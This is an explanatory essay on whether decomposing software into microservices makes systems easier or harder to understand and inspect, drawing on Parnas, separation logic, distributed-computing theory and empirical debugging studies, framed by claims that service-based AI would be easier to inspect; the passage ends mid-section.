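# Are Decomposed Software Systems Easier or Harder to Understand and Inspect?

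## What does it mean to understand or inspect a software system?

Software can run as one program, called a monolith, or as a decomposed system of many small programs, called services or microservices, that exchange messages over a network. Decomposed systems became popular around 2014, and companies such as Amazon, Uber and eBay have adopted them. A small program is easier to read than a large one, but in a decomposed system much of what a customer experiences depends on the messages between programs, which no single team's code contains.

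The trade-off matters for the claim that AI built from many services would be easier to inspect than one unified system. The claim draws on the researcher Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded job. Ordinary software offers a way to test the claim, because engineers have been dividing large programs into services for years and have recorded how this affected their ability to understand the programs.

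### One shop, built two ways

When a customer presses "Buy" on a pair of shoes in an online shop, the shop's software has to read the basket, work out the price, reserve the shoes, charge the card and email a receipt.

In a monolith, these five jobs are five sections of one program. To get a price, the cart section runs the price section directly, in the same memory on the same machine, and gets the answer almost at once. The software consultancy Thoughtworks describes such a program as "a single logical executable", so the team has to rebuild and redeploy the entire shop just to reword the receipt. But a programmer can also run the whole shop under a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and steps through it line by line, and follow one purchase from basket to receipt. The word "monolith" refers only to how the team builds and deploys the program, so the code inside can be tidy or chaotic.

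In the decomposed version, cart, price, stock, payment and email are five services. Each runs as its own program, often on its own machine, and may have its own team and programming language. Each also has an interface, which defines the requests it accepts and the replies it must return. The price service, for example, might accept only a list of items and return their total. Other services can use it only through that interface. Wang, Kadiyala and Rubin list this among the advantages of microservices in *Promises and Challenges of Microservices*, because a programmer in a hurry can't bypass the interface and use another service's code directly.

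The cart service now gets its price through a remote call, sending a request over the network and waiting for the reply. Remote calls fail in ways that calls inside one program do not. The other service may be down or overloaded, or the network may lose the message. Wang and colleagues note that designers have to plan for these failures on every call. Missing replies are awkward to handle. If the cart service sends a request to charge the card and gets no reply, the request may never have arrived, or the payment service may have charged the card and the network lost the reply. The cart service has no way to distinguish these cases, and trying again may charge the customer twice.

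The line between a service and a monolith is blurry in practice. In *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture*, Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan (2023) counted 18,500 active services at Meta on one day in December 2022. The count fell to 7,400 when they excluded software that used service names in unusual ways, mainly a platform that registers each of its tenants' machine-learning models as a separate service. Another Meta service accepts 11,359 different kinds of request and runs from a single large program older than the company's service architecture, so it is more or less a monolith inside a decomposed system. Comparisons that only count services can therefore mislead.

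### Logs, metrics and traces

Programmers can't watch a program run the way they can watch a machine, so they add code that makes the program emit records of its activity, called telemetry. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that supplies tools for emitting telemetry, describes three main kinds.

- A **log** is a series of messages, each with a time attached. The payment service might write "14:05:12, card accepted, order 1042".
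- A **metric** is a number that summarises activity over a period, such as the share of checkouts that failed in the last minute.
- A **trace** records the path of one request through the services. For a single checkout it might show 900 milliseconds in total, of which the payment service took 800.

Logs, metrics and traces each leave something out. A log message often lacks context, such as which call led to it. A metric can show that 3% of checkouts failed without showing whose. A trace follows one request closely if the services pass an identifying label with every call, but it may not show whether the result was right. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a shop that is running 100% of the time but doesn't always add the black shoes when a customer clicks "Add to Cart". The trace of such a click could look normal, with every service replying on time, unless a programmer had set it to record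 which item went into the cart.

### Four tasks that go by the name of understanding

Whether the shop's engineers "understand" it depends on what they are trying to do.

**Reading one part.** Component-level inspection means examining one part of a system through its code, tests, inputs and outputs. For example, a new programmer might check that the price service takes off discounts before it adds tax. This works well when the programmer can use local reasoning, which means drawing sound conclusions about the part without reading the others. Decomposition should help. Wang and colleagues write that developers can concentrate on a small piece without reasoning about a large body of code, and that junior developers and newcomers benefit most. However, they present this as background on why companies choose services, not as something they measured.

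Whole-system inspection means explaining or predicting what all the parts of a system do together. For example, a shop's price team might decide to discount overstocked shoes, so the price service starts calling the stock service. If the stock service is slow on Friday evenings, prices and the checkout will now be slow then too. Foreseeing this delay takes whole-system inspection, because nobody has touched the cart service's code and reading it would give no hint of the change.

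Predicting a service's next calls can be easier than predicting the course of a whole request. Huye and colleagues examined 6.5 million traces from one day at Meta to test how well a service's name, together with the kind of request it had received, predicted what would happen next. The names helped predict which set of services a given service would call, but the point of entry did not predict the properties of the whole trace. In traces that began when users opened their notifications, the median request set off 498 separate pieces of work by services, and the 99th-percentile request set off 8,911. An engineer who also knew a request's contents might have done better than this study, which used only names, but most tools and most people have to start from names.

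**Explaining a past event.** A customer complains that the shop charged her twice on Tuesday. To find out why, the engineers need records of what the code did at 14:05 more than knowledge of what it could do in general. The monolith's records are probably in one place, while the decomposed shop has five sets of them, with five clocks that may disagree. O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, a chapter from a book for software engineers, says that when companies divided their monoliths, engineers could no longer step through their code with traditional debuggers, and the hardest part of debugging became finding where in the system the faulty code was. The writers acknowledge that they sell tools for this problem, so their account may overstate the difficulty. But five services with good traces may be easier to investigate than a monolith that logs almost nothing.

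Inspecting a system can mean letting an outsider audit it. Suppose a card company sends an auditor to confirm that the shop never stores card numbers. The auditor doesn't remember how the system was built, as the engineers do, may have reason to doubt what they say, and sees only the code and records that the shop hands over. Decomposition helps if card numbers go only to the payment service, because the auditor can then read that service closely and skip most of the rest. But someone has to check the whole system to verify that no other service ever receives a card number. On a large system that is a lot of work, and the result soon goes out of date. Meta's services use sixteen programming languages, and only 40% of the ordinary services that Huye and colleagues observed there over 22 months existed for the entire period.

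The same boundary in an architecture can make one of these tasks easier and another harder. The interface around the price service hides its internals from the rest of the system. This helps a programmer working on the cart, who can ignore those internals, but hinders the engineer investigating the double charge, who can't. A study that finds decomposed systems "easier to understand" may have looked only at people reading one part, and its result would not apply to the other tasks without further evidence.

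### Counting the links

Simple arithmetic shows why knowing the parts falls short of knowing the whole. With *n* services, each can call any of the *n* − 1 others, so the number of possible one-way links is

*n*(*n* − 1).

Going from five services to 100 multiplies the number of services by 20 and the number of possible links by 495, from 20 to 9,900. If services stay about the same size, the amount of code to read grows in proportion to the number of services, while the number of possible links grows roughly with the square of that number.

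The formula gives an upper limit, and real systems stay far below it. The shop's checkout uses four of its 20 possible links, from the cart service to each of the others, or five after the price team's change. At Meta, Huye and colleagues found 393,622 links in use out of about 342 million possible, or roughly one in 870, and the median service had four callers. The formula shows that an engineer can know each service well and still not know which of the possible links exist. It doesn't prove that large systems are beyond comprehension, but someone has to find the links that exist, and 393,622 is far more than anyone can read through.

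A monolith with 100 internal sections can have up to 9,900 one-way links among them, as many as a system of 100 services, so decomposition does not create the large number of possible links. A programmer can usually find the links in a monolith by searching one body of code, but a link between services may depend on settings that take effect only when the system runs.

The count also leaves out how each call ends. Suppose each of the checkout's four calls can succeed, be refused or get no reply. If the cart service continues after every outcome, a purchase can go 3⁴ = 81 ways. If it stops at the first call that doesn't succeed, there are only nine: two ways to stop at each of the four calls, plus complete success. The second version is much easier to predict, although both have the same services and links.

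### What "observability" means

Engineers who work on these problems often say they want a system to be "observable". The word comes from control theory, the mathematics of controlling machines and industrial processes, where it has a strict meaning.

In his 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, Rudolf Kalman defined the state of a system as the smallest collection of numbers needed at one moment to predict its later behaviour. The outputs are whatever an observer can measure directly, such as the reading on a car's speedometer. A system is completely observable if an observer can work out its whole state by measuring its outputs over a finite time. The engineering society IEEE expresses the same idea as a requirement that any two different starting states produce outputs an observer can tell apart.

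The state of a car moving at constant speed consists of two numbers, its position *p* and its speed *v*. An observer who measures the position twice, *T* seconds apart, gets *p* and then *p* + *vT*. Subtracting the first measurement from the second and dividing by *T* gives *v*, so the observer has the whole state and the car is observable. An observer who sees only the speedometer reads *v* every time and can never work out where the car is. Kalman proved a general test for linear systems, those in which effects add up in proportion to their causes. If the state consists of *n* numbers, *n* successive measurements must yield *n* independent equations for the system to be observable. If they don't, further measurements won't help.

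Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, proved that a combination of systems can be unobservable even when each system is observable alone. One of his cases involves two identical systems side by side, where only the sum of their outputs is visible. For example, suppose two tanks drain at the same proportional rate into one pipe with a meter on it. If they start with amounts *a* and *b*, the meter shows a flow proportional to (*a* + *b*)e^(−*t*), which reveals the total but not how much each tank held. A meter on each tank would provide that information, and software engineers do roughly the same thing when they make every service emit its own telemetry. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is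 both observable and controllable from outside. These theorems cover systems with known linear equations, which an online shop does not have, so they are only an analogy for software.

Software engineers adopted the word "observability" as they split their systems into services. Twitter (2013) linked the need for its Observability team, which collected about 170 million metrics every minute, to the company's move from a monolith to hundreds of services. A later O'Reilly book defines the term more fully, calling a system observable to the extent that engineers can explain any state it gets into, however strange, without adding new code to investigate it. The book contrasts this with monitoring, in which engineers decide beforehand which failures to watch for.

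Observability has a looser meaning in software than in control theory. Kalman's observer starts with the system's equations and lacks only its present state, and his scheme for recovering that state contains an exact copy of the system's dynamics. An engineer investigating a double charge has no such copy, and usually has to work out both how the system behaves and what state it was in. Hacklines' *Observations on Observability*, an essay based on a 2019 conference talk, objects to the borrowing on similar grounds. It argues that in control theory a calculation determines whether a system is observable, while logs, metrics and traces provide varying degrees of something better called visibility. The objection seems right, though the industry has kept the word. How observable a software system is depends heavily on what programmers chose to record before anything went wrong. If the payment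 service keeps no record of repeated requests, the engineers may be able to confirm that the customer paid twice but never find out why.

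## Why was decomposition expected to make software easier to understand?

Programmers were dividing programs into parts long before they ran the parts on separate machines. They hoped, among other things, that a person could study a large system one part, or module, at a time. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) noted that textbooks recommended dividing programs but usually gave no advice on where to divide them. He added that the systems people most often cited as troublesome were already highly modular.

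### One program, divided two ways

Parnas's example is a program that produces a keyword-in-context index, which lets a reader look up a title by any word in it. The program takes each line, repeatedly moves the first word to the end until it has every rotation, and sorts all the lines' rotations together alphabetically. It would turn "clouds are white" into "are white clouds", "clouds are white" and "white clouds are". A good programmer could write it in a week or two, but Parnas asks the reader to treat it as a large project.

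His first division follows the steps of a flowchart. An input module stores the lines, packing four characters into each memory word. A shift module builds a table of where each rotation begins, an alphabetizing module sorts the table, and an output module prints the result. A fifth module runs the other four in order. Parnas expected most programmers to choose roughly this design. Its modules are small and have well-defined interfaces, but those interfaces are the tables in memory, so code throughout the program depends on how the characters are packed.

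The alternative adds a line-storage module, the only one that accesses the stored characters directly. Other modules call a function, CHAR(*r*, *w*, *c*), which returns character *c* of word *w* in line *r*. The shift module offers a similar function for rotations, so the alphabetizer can read any rotation the same way whether or not it is stored in full.

Parnas then listed five decisions that a programmer might later want to reverse, and worked out which modules would have to change.

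| Decision that changes | Flowchart design | Alternative design |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping every line in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a word | Every module | Line storage |
| Indexing the rotations instead of storing them | Shift, alphabetizer, output | Shift |
| Sorting everything before printing | Alphabetizer, output | Alphabetizer |

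The two designs also differ in how easy they are to understand. To understand the output module in the flowchart design, a programmer has to learn something about the input, shift and alphabetizing modules, because their algorithms explain why the tables look as they do. Parnas concluded that this design "will only be comprehensible as a whole". He thought the alternative avoided this problem, but called this his "subjective judgment". Anyone can check his list of changed modules against the two designs, but he supports his claim about comprehension with only an argument and an opinion, and reports no test with readers.

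### Information hiding and local reasoning

Parnas called his criterion information hiding. The programmer puts each design decision that may change inside one module, and gives that module an interface that reveals as little as possible about it. This is hard to do even in a program small enough to describe on a page. Looking back, Parnas found that he had made a design error by requiring his shift module to list the rotations in a particular order, which needlessly ruled out a version that produced them already alphabetized.

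Information hiding is meant to make local reasoning possible. For example, someone reading the output module can rely on the interface's description of CHAR without reading its implementation. This is sound only if no other code can change the stored lines without going through the line-storage module. In many programs, other code can bypass the module because two parts of a program may hold the address of the same memory cell. O'Hearn, Yang and Reynolds (2009), in *Separation and Information Hiding*, wrote that no existing programming language correctly enforced information hiding for data that can be shared this way.

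Separation logic, a system for proving facts about programs, sets out when local reasoning is sound. Its basic statement is written {P} C {Q}. This means that if P is true before the command C runs, C will use no existing memory except what P describes, and Q will be true if C finishes. The logic also has a special "and", written as a star. P \* R means that the memory divides into two regions that don't overlap, with P true of one and R true of the other. The frame rule, which O'Hearn (2019), in *Separation Logic*, calls the key to scalable reasoning, combines the two:

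from {P} C {Q}, infer {P \* R} C {Q \* R}.

If a programmer has checked a command against the memory it uses, whatever was true of the rest of the memory before the command runs is still true afterwards.

Suppose that in the online shop's program, *x* points to a cell holding the number of black shoes in stock, and *y* points to a cell holding the number of brown shoes. Both numbers are 5. A customer buys a black pair, and the command C changes the number in *x*'s cell to 4. Looking at that cell alone, the programmer can establish

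{*x* points to 5} C {*x* points to 4}.

Taking R to be "*y* points to 5", the frame rule then gives

{*x* points to 5 \* *y* points to 5} C {*x* points to 4 \* *y* points to 5}.

The brown count stays the same, and the programmer didn't have to think about it. The star justifies this step because it requires *x* and *y* to point to different cells. With an ordinary "and", both could point to the same cell, which would hold 5 before the sale, and selling a black pair would then change the brown count too.

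*Software Specification*, a set of lecture notes, gives the rule with a side condition that C must not modify any variable that R mentions. The condition is needed because the star separates memory cells but not the variables that point to them. If C made *y* point to another cell that held 0, "*y* points to 5" would become false even though C never touched the brown shoes' cell.

The star also saves a lot of writing. Reynolds (2002), in an earlier paper also called *Separation Logic*, considers a program that reverses a list in place. Without the star, a programmer has to state in the proof that the reversed part and the remaining part share no memory. If the program must also leave a third list alone, the programmer has to rule out sharing between that list and each of the two parts. With *n* structures there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to keep separate, or 190 for 20 structures. With the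 star, the programmer can describe the 20 structures one after another with 19 stars between them.

O'Hearn and colleagues extended the frame rule from single commands to modules. Under their rule, a proof about code that uses a module through its interface still holds after a programmer rewrites the module's internals, as long as the new internals satisfy the same interface and the calling code doesn't alter the module's private variables. The rule is close to a formal version of Parnas's point about the storage format.

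### From modules to services

Parnas's argument does not require modules to be separate programs. He defined a module as a "responsibility assignment", meaning a piece of work for a programmer, and wrote that his two index programs could conceivably be identical once assembled into runnable form. He worried that the alternative design would be slow because its modules call each other so often, so he suggested a tool that would insert one module's code directly into another. The boundaries might then not be clear in the finished program. His argument therefore supports good boundaries in any program, including a monolith, but gives no reason to put a network between the parts.

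Early proponents of microservices also favored a network between components because it makes boundaries hard to ignore. Lewis and Fowler (2014), in *Microservices*, the Thoughtworks article that helped popularize the term, write that most programming languages have no good way to declare a published interface, so often only documentation and discipline stop a programmer from reaching into another module's internals. They had seen good teams build monoliths whose structure decayed over the years. A service boundary is firmer because, in the terms of separation logic, two services on different machines can't hold the address of the same memory cell. The cart service, for example, can't accidentally overwrite the price service's data.

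Lewis and Fowler also say that a large monolith can span so many areas of the business that individual team members struggle to fit them into their short-term memory. They recommend giving each service to one team and building it around a business capability, such as payments, instead of a technical layer, such as the database. Their advice on service boundaries resembles Parnas's. They recommend keeping code that changes at the same time together, and say that two services that repeatedly need changing at the same time should probably be merged.

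Services can still fail Parnas's test. If all five services in the online shop read and write one shared table of orders, and the payment team changes how the table stores an address, the other four teams have to change their code too, just as in the flowchart design. Services separated by a network can't share memory, but they can still share a database. This is one reason to let each service manage its own data, which Lewis and Fowler say is the preferred approach in microservices.

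Lewis and Fowler were more cautious than many of the people who cited them. They warned that if the parts don't fit together cleanly, splitting a program only moves complexity from the components into the connections, where it is less explicit and harder to control. A reader who looks inside one small, simple service may think the system has become simpler while missing the messy connections between services. They also warned that a badly placed boundary is much harder to move once it separates services, since moving code means coordinating every program that uses the interface. Their favourable evidence came from their own projects and those of teams they knew. They acknowledged that skilled teams tend to adopt new techniques first, and that not enough time had passed to see how such systems age.

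### What an interface can't hide about a network

Twenty years earlier, Waldo, Wyant and colleagues at Sun Microsystems had argued in *A Note on Distributed Computing* (1994) that a remote component differs from a local one in ways that no interface can hide. They were responding to a plan, popular at the time, to let programmers write calls the same way whether the component being called was in the same program or on a distant machine. They identified four differences: speed, access to memory, partial failure and concurrency.

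They put the difference in speed between local and remote calls at four to five orders of magnitude. If an index program calls CHAR a million times, at 10 nanoseconds per local call, the calls take a hundredth of a second. If line storage were a remote service, the same calls would take between 100 and 1,000 seconds. A programmer would have to redesign the interface to send many lines at once. Lewis and Fowler concede that remote interfaces need to be coarser in this way and are often more awkward to use. So an interface that is ideal for hiding information inside one program may be useless between services.

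Waldo and colleagues thought that engineers might be able to hide the differences in speed and memory, but not those in partial failure and concurrency. Partial failure means that one machine or network link fails while the others keep running, so the shop's cart service may be unable to determine whether a card payment went through. Inside a single program, either the call ends or the whole program fails.

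Their main example is a program that puts jobs into a queue for another program to carry out. The program crashes when the queue takes too long to reply, so its programmer makes it retry until it succeeds. Some jobs then run more than once, for the same reason that a retry can charge a customer twice. The programmer blames the queue's supplier, but the queue can't discard duplicates, since two identical entries might be two real jobs. Attaching an identifying number to each request would fix the problem, but the standard interface has no place for one. The queue works as specified and retrying is a sensible policy, so an inspector could approve each program separately and miss the fault.

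Concurrency makes retries even more dangerous. Suppose one program deletes a name from a shared directory but never receives the confirmation. Before it retries, a second program adds the same name. The retry then deletes the second program's entry. Waldo and colleagues note that better code on either side can't completely prevent this unless the interface offers a way to lock the directory.

Waldo and colleagues also gave a real example, NFS, Sun's system for keeping files on a remote machine. NFS kept the interface that programs already used for local disks, which had no good way to report that a server wasn't answering. If administrators let calls to an unresponsive server fail, programs that didn't expect failure could corrupt their files. If they made programs wait instead, one crashed server froze many workstations, including some that seemed to have no connection with it, and tracing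 the cause was very difficult. Waldo and colleagues nonetheless called NFS arguably the most successful distributed application yet produced, though limited to fairly small, centrally managed networks.

These examples are consistent with information hiding. A programmer calling a remote queue still doesn't need to know how it stores its entries, but does need to know that it is remote, what happens to a repeated request and how to recover from a missing reply. The interface between services has to specify more than the interface between modules in one program, and someone reading a single service has more to understand.

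### Behaviour that nobody promised

Even a carefully written interface describes only what its author promised, but callers can come to rely on anything they observe. Engineers at Google use the name Hyrum's law for the rule that, once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each observable behaviour of the system behind it.

A common example is the order in which a hash table, a structure many programs use to store items, returns those items. The hash table's author usually doesn't promise to preserve that order. Google describes how a library might copy the items into a reply to a program on another machine, whose programmer then comes to depend on their order. An engineer who later speeds up the hash table could break that program without changing the interface.

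Google found one such dependency in a couple of thousand of its tests, according to documentation quoted in *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026). The tests depended on how sorting and related functions ordered their results, although the standard C++ sorting function doesn't guarantee any particular order for items that rank equally, such as two shoes at the same price. This was an obstacle for the maintainers of a C++ library, who wanted to replace a sorting algorithm that could be very slow on some inputs.

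Their answer was an optional setting that shuffles the items before sorting them. Equal items then come out in varying orders, so tests that rely on one order fail while programmers can still fix them. The technique has limits. Google notes that some languages randomize the order of hash tables for the same reason, and that some programs now use this as a crude source of random numbers, so removing the randomness would break them.

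This weakens one of the main attractions of local reasoning for an inspector. The price team can read all of its own code, confirm that a change respects the interface, and still break the checkout because the cart service relied on prices arriving in a certain order or within 50 milliseconds. Somebody has to look at the callers to discover such a dependency. The same problem arises in a monolith, but it is usually easier there to find the callers and run their tests. Hyrum's law is a generalization from experience at a company whose interfaces can have enormous numbers of users, so it should matter less for a service with four callers, the median at Meta.

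### Can proofs about the parts add up?

If local reasoning works, it should be possible to prove facts about each part of a system and combine them into a proof about the whole. Leslie Lamport, who has spent much of his career proving facts about distributed systems, argued in *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* (1998) that this is usually a poor approach. He was addressing the common practice of dividing a system into its running processes and reasoning about each one separately.

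In a short comment on the paper, Lamport calls the approach "rather silly" and gives the example of mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes never do a certain thing at the same time. In the online shop, two checkouts must never update the stock record for the last pair of shoes at once. The natural proof uses a global invariant, a statement about the whole system that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here it might be "at most one checkout holds the lock on the stock record". This invariant covers all the checkouts together, so nobody can prove it by studying one checkout alone.

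The paper's example is a digital clock whose hour and minute displays change one after the other, so that between 8:59 and 9:00 it briefly shows 8:00 or 9:59. Lamport splits the clock into an hour process and a minute process, and the description of each has to refer to the other's variables. He argues that this happens whenever processes communicate. Splitting the proof then rearranges the same steps and adds the work of writing down what each process assumes about the others.

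However, decomposition could make proofs much shorter. Lamport estimates that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the system's description. He compares a 50-line algorithm with a 1,900-line description of part of a real computer, and expects the second proof to be about 1,500 times longer. If the 1,900 lines could be divided into 38 fully independent parts of 50 lines, then by the same estimate the proofs would be only 38 times longer in total. The benefit shrinks as the parts depend more on each other.

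Defenders of compositional proof reply that dependence is manageable if the specifications describe it. In rely-guarantee reasoning, each part's specification includes a rely condition, which states what interference the part can tolerate from the others, and a guarantee, which states what interference it may cause. Each checkout's guarantee might be that it changes the stock record only while it holds the lock, and its rely condition might be that every other checkout does the same. An inspector can then check each checkout's code separately and confirm that every guarantee satisfies the others' rely conditions, though the lock still needs its own proof.

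This looks circular, since each part behaves well only if the others do, and Lamport shows that a rule of this kind is invalid in general. It does work for safety properties, which say that something bad never happens, provided there are restrictions on which variables each part may change. If a promise were ever broken, some part would have to break one first, and at that moment all the others would still be keeping theirs. This argument fails for promises that something good will eventually happen, which need a more complicated rule. For example, if the cart service promises to confirm an order once the payment service has confirmed it, and the payment service promises the reverse, both can keep their promises while the customer waits forever.

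Lamport's disagreement with the defenders is narrower than his subtitle suggests. He helped work out the rule in Abadi and Lamport (1995), *Conjoining Specifications*, and a companion paper, *Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems*, calls the approach "useful in substantial verification problems". In *Composition* he accepted that splitting a proof is worthwhile when the parts are small enough for a computer to check every possible behaviour. He also accepted that it is unavoidable for a component that will be used in several systems, as many services are. But he doubted that engineers would have much practical use for proofs about such components within the next 15 years.

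In 2013 Facebook bought the company behind Infer, a tool based on separation logic that uses a more modest kind of compositional reasoning. O'Hearn, who co-founded that company, reports that a leading tool that analysed whole programs had managed about 10,000 lines of code. The method behind Infer works out a specification for each procedure without looking at the code that calls it, and researchers applied this method to three million lines of Linux. At Facebook, Infer checks programmers' changes as they submit them and catches thousands of bugs a month. It looks for limited kinds of error, such as misuse of memory, and does not prove that a program does what its users want. Proving full correctness has taken far more work. One project needed 216,000 lines of proof for 1,300 lines of an operating system. Infer examines procedures in source code, so programmers get the benefits of local reasoning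 without having to run those procedures as separate services.

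## Do developers work faster or slower on a decomposed system?

Decomposing a system could speed up programmers by letting them read and change one small service and leave the rest alone, as defenders of local reasoning hope. But if the links between services matter more, programmers may spend much of their time finding out which service to read. Researchers have rarely timed people on both kinds of system. One experiment compared the two directly, and its results favored the monolith. A comparison of open-source projects was too small to settle the question. The other studies looked only at decomposed systems, so they help explain what makes such systems slow to work on but can't show by themselves whether monoliths are faster to work on.

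### The same system in two versions

Simhandl, Paulweber and Zdun (2023), in *Developer's Cognitive Effort Maintaining Monoliths vs. Microservices*, randomly assigned 42 people to do maintenance work on either a monolithic or a microservice version of a trading system often used in software research. The participants had to find the code behind a particular feature and change the code while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

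The group with the monolith performed better, and the two groups also differed in how long they took to find the feature and how much visual effort they spent on it. These differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, but they were not necessarily large.

The participants' eye movements suggest a possible reason. A programmer can read unfamiliar code top-down, by guessing how the program is organized and looking for code that fits the guess, or bottom-up, by reading individual lines and working out from them how the program works. Participants with the microservice version read bottom-up more often. Programmers tend to do this when they have no good guess to start from, so the boundaries between services may not have helped these participants much in deciding where to look.

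Participants were assigned randomly, so better programmers choosing monoliths can't explain the result. But looking for a feature may suit a monolith, because the programmer can search one body of code without first working out which service to open. Newcomers to a decomposed system can concentrate on a small piece, as proponents of decomposition say, only after someone has told them which piece. Participants might have done as well or better with microservices if they had known the right service from the start. The experiment also used a single system, and many companies adopt services because their software has grown too large for one team.

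### Hours spent on 22 faults

Finding a fault is harder than finding a feature, since the programmer may not know what the faulty code looks like. Zhou, Peng and colleagues interviewed 16 engineers from 12 companies for *Fault Analysis and Debugging of Microservice Systems* (2018), asking about systems with 50 to more than 1,000 services. The engineers described 22 faults they had dealt with and estimated how many hours each took to locate and fix.

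Seven of the faults were internal, meaning the mistake was inside one service. In one, a shop displayed prices in the wrong format for French customers. Ten were interaction faults, caused by how services worked together. For example, one system sent messages without controlling their order, so users saw them in the wrong sequence. The other five were in the environment. In one, a Java program's memory settings conflicted with the limits on its container.

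According to the paper's text, engineers needed an average of 9.5 hours for a fault involving one service, 20 for two, 40 for three and 48 for more than three. The paper's list of cases gives averages of about 8 hours for one service and 41 for more than three, which fit its overall average of 28.5 hours. Either way, the time rises about fivefold. The table uses the listed cases and adds a column for interaction faults alone.

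| Services involved | Number of faults | Average hours, all faults | Average hours, interaction faults only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | none |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 48 |
| 4 or more | 10 | 41 | 34 |

The last column doesn't rise, so the number of services probably didn't make the difference. Interaction faults took 37 hours on average, compared with 8 for internal ones, and all seven faults involving one service were internal. The symptom of an internal fault often shows where the fault is. For example, an engineer who sees a badly formatted price can go straight to the code that formats prices. However, the last column covers only ten faults, and the engineers who investigated them used different tools.

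The study can't show how much of those 37 hours came from decomposition, because nobody timed engineers on equivalent faults in a monolith. The researchers and the engineers judged that interaction faults are particular to microservices, but this seems too favorable to monoliths. In one case the steps of a price calculation ran in an unexpected order, and in another a component returned an unexpected result in a special case. Both can happen inside a single program, especially one that does several things at once.

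The hours are also estimates from memory. The engineers checked them with colleagues and against their issue trackers, but Zhou et al. acknowledge that some may be inaccurate. Engineers asked to recall faults may well think of the hard ones first.

Better records seemed to help. For interaction faults, engineers spent an average of 20 hours when they used traces, 35 when they used logs they could search and chart, and 45 when they read plain logs. The average for traces comes from only two faults. The engineers chose their own methods, and in three of the ten cases they read plain logs although their teams had something better.

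### The same faults, with different tools

To compare the tools more fairly, the researchers built TrainTicket, a ticket-booking system with 41 services, and reproduced all 22 faults in it. Six graduate students who knew the system then debugged them. For each fault, the researchers randomly assigned a different student to each kind of tool. Students could give up if any step took longer than two hours.

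For interaction faults, the students averaged 5.8 hours with plain logs, 4.2 with searchable logs and 3.0 with traces. The tools ranked in the same order in the interviews, but engineers' preferences can't explain the students' times. Internal faults took only 1.3 hours with plain logs, and four of the seven were so easy that there was no need to try the other tools. However, only one student tried each combination of fault and tool, and TrainTicket is smaller than most of the companies' systems.

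One fault gave privileged customers too small a refund when they cancelled a ticket, because a login token didn't reach some of the services that needed it. Students using either kind of log suspected the food service, since the refunds it calculated looked low. The student with a trace could see that the cancellation had also called a configuration service, whose logs contained a refund rate as low as 36%. This led the student closer to the fault.

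The researchers also let students compare the trace of a failed request with that of a successful one. For the nine interaction faults they tried this on, the average time fell from 3.2 hours to 2.1. The comparison didn't always work immediately. In one case, a booking could fail depending on which station's tickets an administrator was examining. The traces of failed and successful bookings looked the same until the students grouped the order service's records by the service's state. They had to choose which aspects of that state to try, and in a system with thousands of possibilities, that choice would depend heavily on experience.

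Every student missed the same two faults, whichever tool they used. One was the conflict over memory limits, and the other was an encryption setting that slowed down many services a little. Both were in the system's configuration, so a student could have read every service's business logic without finding them.

### How often can a programmer stay inside one service?

Slow debugging across services would matter less if most work stayed within one service. In *How do Microservices Evolve?*, Assunção, Krüger and colleagues tested this by counting how often a single commit (a set of changes submitted together) changed the business logic of several services. They examined 7,319 commits from 11 open-source systems.

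The systems varied widely in how often a commit stayed within one service. In one system, 113 of the 139 commits that changed business logic touched only a single service. In a demonstration shop from Google, programmers changed the shipping, product catalog and checkout services together in 13 commits, and shipping alone in only eight. They never changed the email service by itself. One commit touched seven of the shop's 11 services.

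Some changes spanned several services because of a deliberate design choice. To make ordering more reliable, the shop's developers had to change the catalog, shipping and checkout services, because no single service was responsible for orders. Assunção and colleagues note that such a service would have been a bottleneck, since every order would have passed through it. The developers accepted having to change three services so that the shop could handle more customers. This complicates Lewis and Fowler's advice to consider merging services that repeatedly change together.

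Programmers also spent much of their effort outside the business logic. In the median system, 52% of file changes were technical, such as updates to configuration, deployment scripts and libraries. A monolith needs this maintenance too, and its sections also change together, but the study had no matching set of monoliths for comparison. It therefore shows that services are less independent than their designers intend, but not whether they are less independent than the sections of a monolith.

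Most of the 11 systems were small examples, with four to 16 services, that developers had published to demonstrate good practice. Programmers may bundle unrelated changes into one commit, which would make services look more entangled than they are. Conversely, a company that keeps each service's code in a separate repository could have heavily entangled services that look independent, because every commit touches only one service even when a change requires several commits. The researchers had to exclude one system that was organized this way.

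### The quality of the interface

When a change involves another service, the programmer first encounters that service through its interface. Bogner, Wójcik and Zimmermann (2024), in *How Do Microservice API Patterns Impact Understandability?*, tested six common interface design patterns. Their 65 participants, a mix of students and professionals, each answered 12 short questions about example interfaces. Half the examples used a pattern, and half provided the same function without it.

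The researchers scored each answer with the formula

score = correctness × (1 − time ÷ longest time),

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the longest time is that of the slowest participant on the same question. Someone who answered correctly in 50 seconds, when the slowest person took 200, would score 0.75.

Five of the six patterns raised scores significantly. Four had small effects of 0.27 to 0.42 standard deviations. The largest effect, 0.66, came from nesting related data in a tree instead of listing it flat. On one question about trees, 67% of participants answered correctly with the tree, compared with 17% without it, but everyone answered the other correctly either way. The sixth pattern, which lets a programmer bundle several requests into one, showed no significant benefit. When participants wrote a request to delete four groceries from a warehouse's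 records, they made fewer mistakes with the bundled version but took longer.

Each question covered one interface, and participants typically finished all 12 in about 15 minutes, so the task was closer to reading one part than to explaining a whole system. The experiment also compared service interfaces only with each other, not with a monolith. Its results still suggest caution about findings from a single system, including the trading system in the eye-tracking experiment. Developers could do worse on a decomposed system with clumsy interfaces than on a monolith, but equally well on a better-designed decomposed system.

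### Whole projects over a year

A slowdown in one kind of task might still be worth it if projects moved faster overall. To see whether they did, *Does microservice adoption impact the velocity?* (Saarimäki, Robredo and colleagues, 2025) compared 58 open-source GitHub projects that had used microservices from early on with 207 monolithic ones. It measured the average number of days it took to close an issue, such as a bug or feature request, after it was reported, first when each project was one year old and again when it was two.

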